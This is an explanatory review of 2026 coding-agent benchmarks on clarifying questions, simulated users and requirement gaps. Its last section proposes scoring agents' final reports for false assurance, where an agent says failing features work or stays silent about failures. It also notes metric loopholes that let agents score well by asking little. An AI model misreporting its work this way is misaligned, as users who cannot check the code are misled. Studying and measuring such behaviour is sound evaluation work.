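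For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students deleted one to three facts by hand from each of 419 programming puzzles and turned each deleted fact into a "key question" with one right answer. If the agent's question matches a key question, the simulated user gives that answer. Otherwise it replies that nothing is ambiguous there. This makes scoring simple, but a sensible question that the students did not foresee counts as wasted. An agent that asked the physiotherapist whether any of her patients share an e-mail address could score worse for it.

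### Measuring the questions and the software

Suppose a test of the booking site has four key questions. The agent asks six questions, three of which are on the list.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of key questions asked | Key questions the agent asked ÷ all key questions | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Precision | Key questions the agent asked ÷ all questions it asked | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |
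| Questions per task | Average number of questions | 6 for this task |
| Acceptance rate | Share of tasks in which the software passes every acceptance test | 40% if 4 of 10 sites pass |

An agent could get a perfect score on the first measure by asking about everything, and on the second by asking one obvious question and stopping. Researchers therefore need both. The number of questions is only a rough guide to the burden on the user.

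Fang and colleagues also wanted to reward agents for asking the important questions early. Their main score, the turn-discounted key question rate, is

> Σ *hᵢ* ÷ log₂(*i* + 1), divided by the highest total possible

where *hᵢ* is 1 if question number *i* is a new key question and 0 otherwise. A key question earns 1 point if the agent asks it first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. But the highest possible total counts only as many questions as the agent asked. If a puzzle has three key questions and the agent asks one of them, then starts coding, it scores 1 ÷ 1, a perfect result.

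A second score, optimal round adherence, corrects for this by comparing the length of the conversation with the ideal length. The agent took two rounds instead of the ideal four, counting the final reply with the code, so it scores 0.5. But an agent that asks three useless questions gets full marks, so anyone comparing agents has to look at both scores.

The best of the six models, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.30 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second. When a puzzle had two missing facts, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12 on the first measure whether or not it reasoned at length before replying. Newer models may not be much better. In the ConTra experiments, which used the same puzzles and mostly 2026 models, agents that were just told to ask when necessary still missed most of the key questions.

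Efficiency scores need similar care. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters 750 programming puzzles in three ways each: removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A fixed script supplies the user's answers, so every agent gets the same ones. Its "average turns to clarify" is the average turn at which the agent settles each missing condition. GPT-5-Coder scored 1.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.4. But the average leaves out conditions the agent never settles, so an agent that settles one of five conditions in its first turn scores 1, which looks better than the 3 of an agent that settles all five, one per turn. The paper also describes the difference between scores of 0.867 and 0.855 as 8 to 9 percentage points, so its smaller comparisons deserve some caution.

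### SWE-Clar: real commissions with details missing

*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses tasks that are much closer to building a booking site than a puzzle of this kind is. The tasks come from 100 software jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the client's first request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer, then extracted the requirements, including some that the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks.

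The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder with some of the project's files. It can ask the simulated client any number of questions, but only before it starts building. GPT-5.6 Luna plays both the client and a supervisor who checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.

The test then continues from this conversation in two runs. In one, the agent builds the software without further help, and passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it builds nothing and answers roughly five questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. A correct answer earns 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Li and colleagues keep the runs separate because a question about refunds could remind the agent to include refunds in the software.

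| Model | Software passed | Understanding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

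The ranking of the top models is uncertain. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and from 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also extracted the requirements and helped write the tests, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 already have successors.

The acceptance rate is a strict measure, because a project fails if it misses a single requirement. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements. An owner might accept a site that met nine out of ten, depending on which one it missed.

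### What the gaps mean

Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions.

| Share of software that passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions raised Luna's score by 43 percentage points. Luna scored another 26 points higher when it was given complete requirements, because when it had to ask, it did not find out everything it needed or did not make good use of the answers. Even with complete requirements it scored only 75%, losing the remaining 25 points because it could not build the software correctly. A platform that relied on Luna could therefore gain about as much from better questioning as from better programming.

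The 6% probably makes guessing look worse than it would be for a booking site. Automatic tests only work if a program starts in a specific way and uses specific names for its data, and the agents had to ask to find out some of these details. A program could do what the client wanted and still fail because it used a different name for a field, which the physiotherapist would never notice.

The agents also stopped asking early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the others from the project's files. They also sometimes misunderstood what the client told them, as 3% to 6% of the answers about fully explained requirements were wrong.

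For 6% to 8% of all requirements, depending on the model, agents explained the requirement correctly but then failed to build it. In one task, Luna correctly stated that damaged data should cause an error, while an empty history was fine. But its program turned one kind of damaged data into an empty list and reported no error. The software therefore still needs to be tested even when the agent can explain a rule correctly.

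When Li and colleagues also let the agents keep asking questions while they built, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that late answers get mixed up with earlier assumptions and half-finished code. This is evidence against building first, but only weak evidence when the user can see a preview, because the simulated client never saw the program.

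### Whole projects, natural omissions and preferences

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 larger projects that they had to build from scratch. The researchers described existing open-source programs in detail, then cut each description to about 4% of its length. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user could give only prepared answers, or a stock reply when none fitted, so that it could not invent requirements.

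Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the individual tests, the best result. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, although it uncovered more of the hidden requirements (74% against 70%). At most 13 of 480 projects from any model passed every test, so measured success depends heavily on whether one counts individual tests or complete projects.

In another experiment, on 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave agents the short request with all the prepared answers attached, leaving them nothing to find out. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original description. Perhaps a list of separate answers is harder to build from than one coherent document. If so, an agent that has finished questioning the physiotherapist should combine her answers into a single description before it starts building.

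Researchers who delete facts from a complete description may not leave out the same things that real users do. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, avoided this by using 163 real requests to fix or extend existing programs, as originally worded. They used the finished code and the developers' discussions to identify an average of 4.5 points missing from each request. For example, one user complained that a program removed spaces when it imported a certain type of file, but did not mention that the program should keep treating another type as before.

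On SWE-RPG, the agents resolved 31.5% of the requests on average. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5% to 46% of all runs failed mainly because the agent missed a requirement. In most combinations, this caused more failures than planning or coding did. These shares may be somewhat too high because the model that classified the failures assigned each one to the earliest stage that went wrong, so if an agent misread a request and then wrote faulty code, the run counts only as a requirements failure. SWE-RPG has no simulated user to answer questions, so it measures how well agents infer what people leave out but not how well they ask about it.

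Some design questions have no single right answer, such as whether a booking site should put speed or detail first. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) describes SpecBench, a benchmark that covers such questions. The agent sees a request and the user's earlier conversations, asks a limited number of questions, then predicts the user's other design choices and drafts a specification. The paper reports that agents that used all their questions did not necessarily write better specifications. An agent built by SpecBench's developers asked significantly fewer questions and did better, because it first predicted the answers it could. SpecBench does not test finished software, so a well-written specification could score highly even if no agent managed to build it.

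### Feedback during the work

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who, like a real owner, stays involved during the work. The user starts with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each step, and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the 75 tasks when it had all the requirements at the start, but 27% when the user introduced them gradually.

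The researchers gave each of the 287 failures one or more labels. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the user had mentioned earlier and the agent had never built. Forgetting requirements is a serious fault in an agent for non-programmers. If the physiotherapist says in the first week that new problems need forty minutes, she will not expect to repeat it in the third week.

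A further 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues treat these as probable errors in the test, which is fair, since the agent had no way to know about the requirements. With a real owner, handling unstated requirements would be an ordinary part of the agent's job.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilds 109 tasks from recorded sessions between people and coding agents. A simulated user with the original person's aims watches the new agent work and speaks up when that person would have. Besides correctness, the benchmark measures "user correction", the number of explicit corrections plus 0.2 for each gentler hint. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs with an average user correction score of 1.38, compared with 40% and 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7.

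User corrections are a good measure of the burden on a programmer, but they could be misleading on a platform that serves non-programmers. If an agent built a calendar that worked flawlessly but exposed patients' records, a user who couldn't detect the exposure wouldn't correct it.

### Simulated users who know too much

The simulated clients in these tests, like the simulated users in training, know things that a non-programmer does not. SWE-Clar's client has instructions to specify, when asked, exactly how to start the program and every relevant input and output, including nested data fields. SWE-Interact's simulated user imitates a senior developer because that was the most common type of user in the recorded sessions.

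These tests therefore cannot show whether an agent asks questions that the physiotherapist would understand. An agent that asks in technical terms may even do better on them, because technical questions lead to precise answers.

The simulated clients are also more accurate than real ones. SWE-Clar's supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 replies, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right. This was a sensible way to make the test fair, but real clients have nobody to correct their mistakes, so a good agent needs to notice when an answer is inconsistent with the client's other answers.

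The type of user also affects the results. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their senior-developer user with a neutral one who explained the requirements on request, four of the five models solved more tasks. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four types of user, drawn from real coding conversations.

### How closely they match real people

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and the other with a simulated user, and asked which user was real. The four chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the test concerns users of existing software projects, and the researchers acknowledge that it has limited coverage of ambiguous, open-ended tasks.

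Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that large models such as GPT-5 wrote long, hedged messages when they played users, much like an assistant. The researchers trained a small model to write messages that a judge could not tell from a real person's. In a test with 360 people, each comparison showed a real message beside a simulated one. Participants picked the trained model's message as the real one 57% of the time for chat conversations and 50% of the time for Reddit comments.

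A simulated user should know only what the real user knows, as well as sound like them, and none of these comparisons tested the simulated user's knowledge. A simulated physiotherapist could write short, slightly impatient messages with a spelling mistake or two and still know what row-level security is.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested whether a simulated user reacts sensibly to an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one, which is closer to what a platform needs. The researchers told some agents to avoid actions that the real user had objected to, and others to repeat them. The agents that avoided these actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, clearly better than chance but far from always. Which of five models ranked first depended on how the users stated and developed their aims, so the best model for senior developers might not be the best choice for the physiotherapist.

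Sixteen people used different models to replay their own past sessions, and 14 changed their ranking of the models as a result. This suggests people's impressions from ordinary use are not very reliable either.

### The case for studying people

*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on agents that work alone, while the harder problem now is how people explain what they want, steer an agent and check its work. It also describes current simulated users as too alike and too cooperative, whereas real people have expectations they do not voice and change their minds halfway through.

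Wang and colleagues argue that better agents won't make this research unnecessary, because somebody still has to make the decisions that depend on personal taste or private knowledge. They are right at least about the physiotherapist's business rules.

A more serious objection is that studies with people are slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues propose better simulated users, based partly on developers' activity on GitHub, along with data from everyday use of coding tools. GitHub would help little in simulating non-programmers, most of whom have no activity there. App-building platforms have much more relevant conversations, but these can contain private business information, so the companies would need their customers' permission to share them.

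The paper's most useful idea for non-programmers is its measure of "verifiability", which is how often a person judges the software correctly. Suppose ten owners each examine ten booking sites, half of which expose patient records. If they approve nearly all of them, they are right about half the time, no better than chance. An agent whose reports and checks helped them be right 90 times out of 100 would be much safer, even if its software was no better. Wang and colleagues also point out that unit tests, small automatic checks of code, may suit non-technical users poorly.

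### A test for an owner who cannot program

Like better training, a test that fits the physiotherapist would need a simulated client who knows only her own business and sometimes agrees to things she does not understand. Researchers could ask a few dozen practice owners the questions agents typically ask, then use the answers to decide what this client knows and how often she agrees without understanding.

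Researchers would then run security checks on the finished site that neither the client nor the agent has seen, including attempted intrusions. They should report the results separately, because an average could hide the fact that a site exposed records.

The third part would score the truthfulness of the final report. Suppose a site fails 4 of its 20 requirements, and the agent's report admits one failure, omits another, and says the other two features work. Its rate of false assurance is 50%, and its rate of silence is 25%. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, or an agent could get a perfect score by warning that every feature might fail. Since a very good agent might have no failures to admit, the test should include an obstacle no agent can overcome, such as an e-mail service that rejects every password.

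Much of this already exists in separate pieces.

| Part of the test | What exists | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic projects | SWE-Clar's tasks from paid jobs | More small businesses, and software with pages to look at |
| A client with limited knowledge | ICAE-Bench's prepared answers; lists of what simulated users know, in *Clarify User Expertise* | Evidence of what real owners know, and wrong answers |
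| Security checks | Audits and benchmarks of AI-written code | The same checks on software that began with a non-programmer's request |
| Truthfulness of the report | SWE-Clar's comparison of explanations with code; OpenAI's test for obstacles that a model does not mention | A comparison of every claim in the final report with the test results |

SWE-Clar comes close to the last part. It tells agents to identify honestly anything they have not finished, but does not score them on it. Its separate run for questions takes place before the agent has built anything, and moving it to the end would be a fairly small change. The researchers could then ask the agent, "Can someone without an account see a patient's appointments?", and compare the answer with what happened when a test program tried to see them without an account.

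A small group of real owners should also take the test, each commissioning a site and deciding whether to publish it. If they cannot answer questions the simulated client answered, or if they approve sites it would have rejected, the researchers should correct the simulated client before using it to rank agents.
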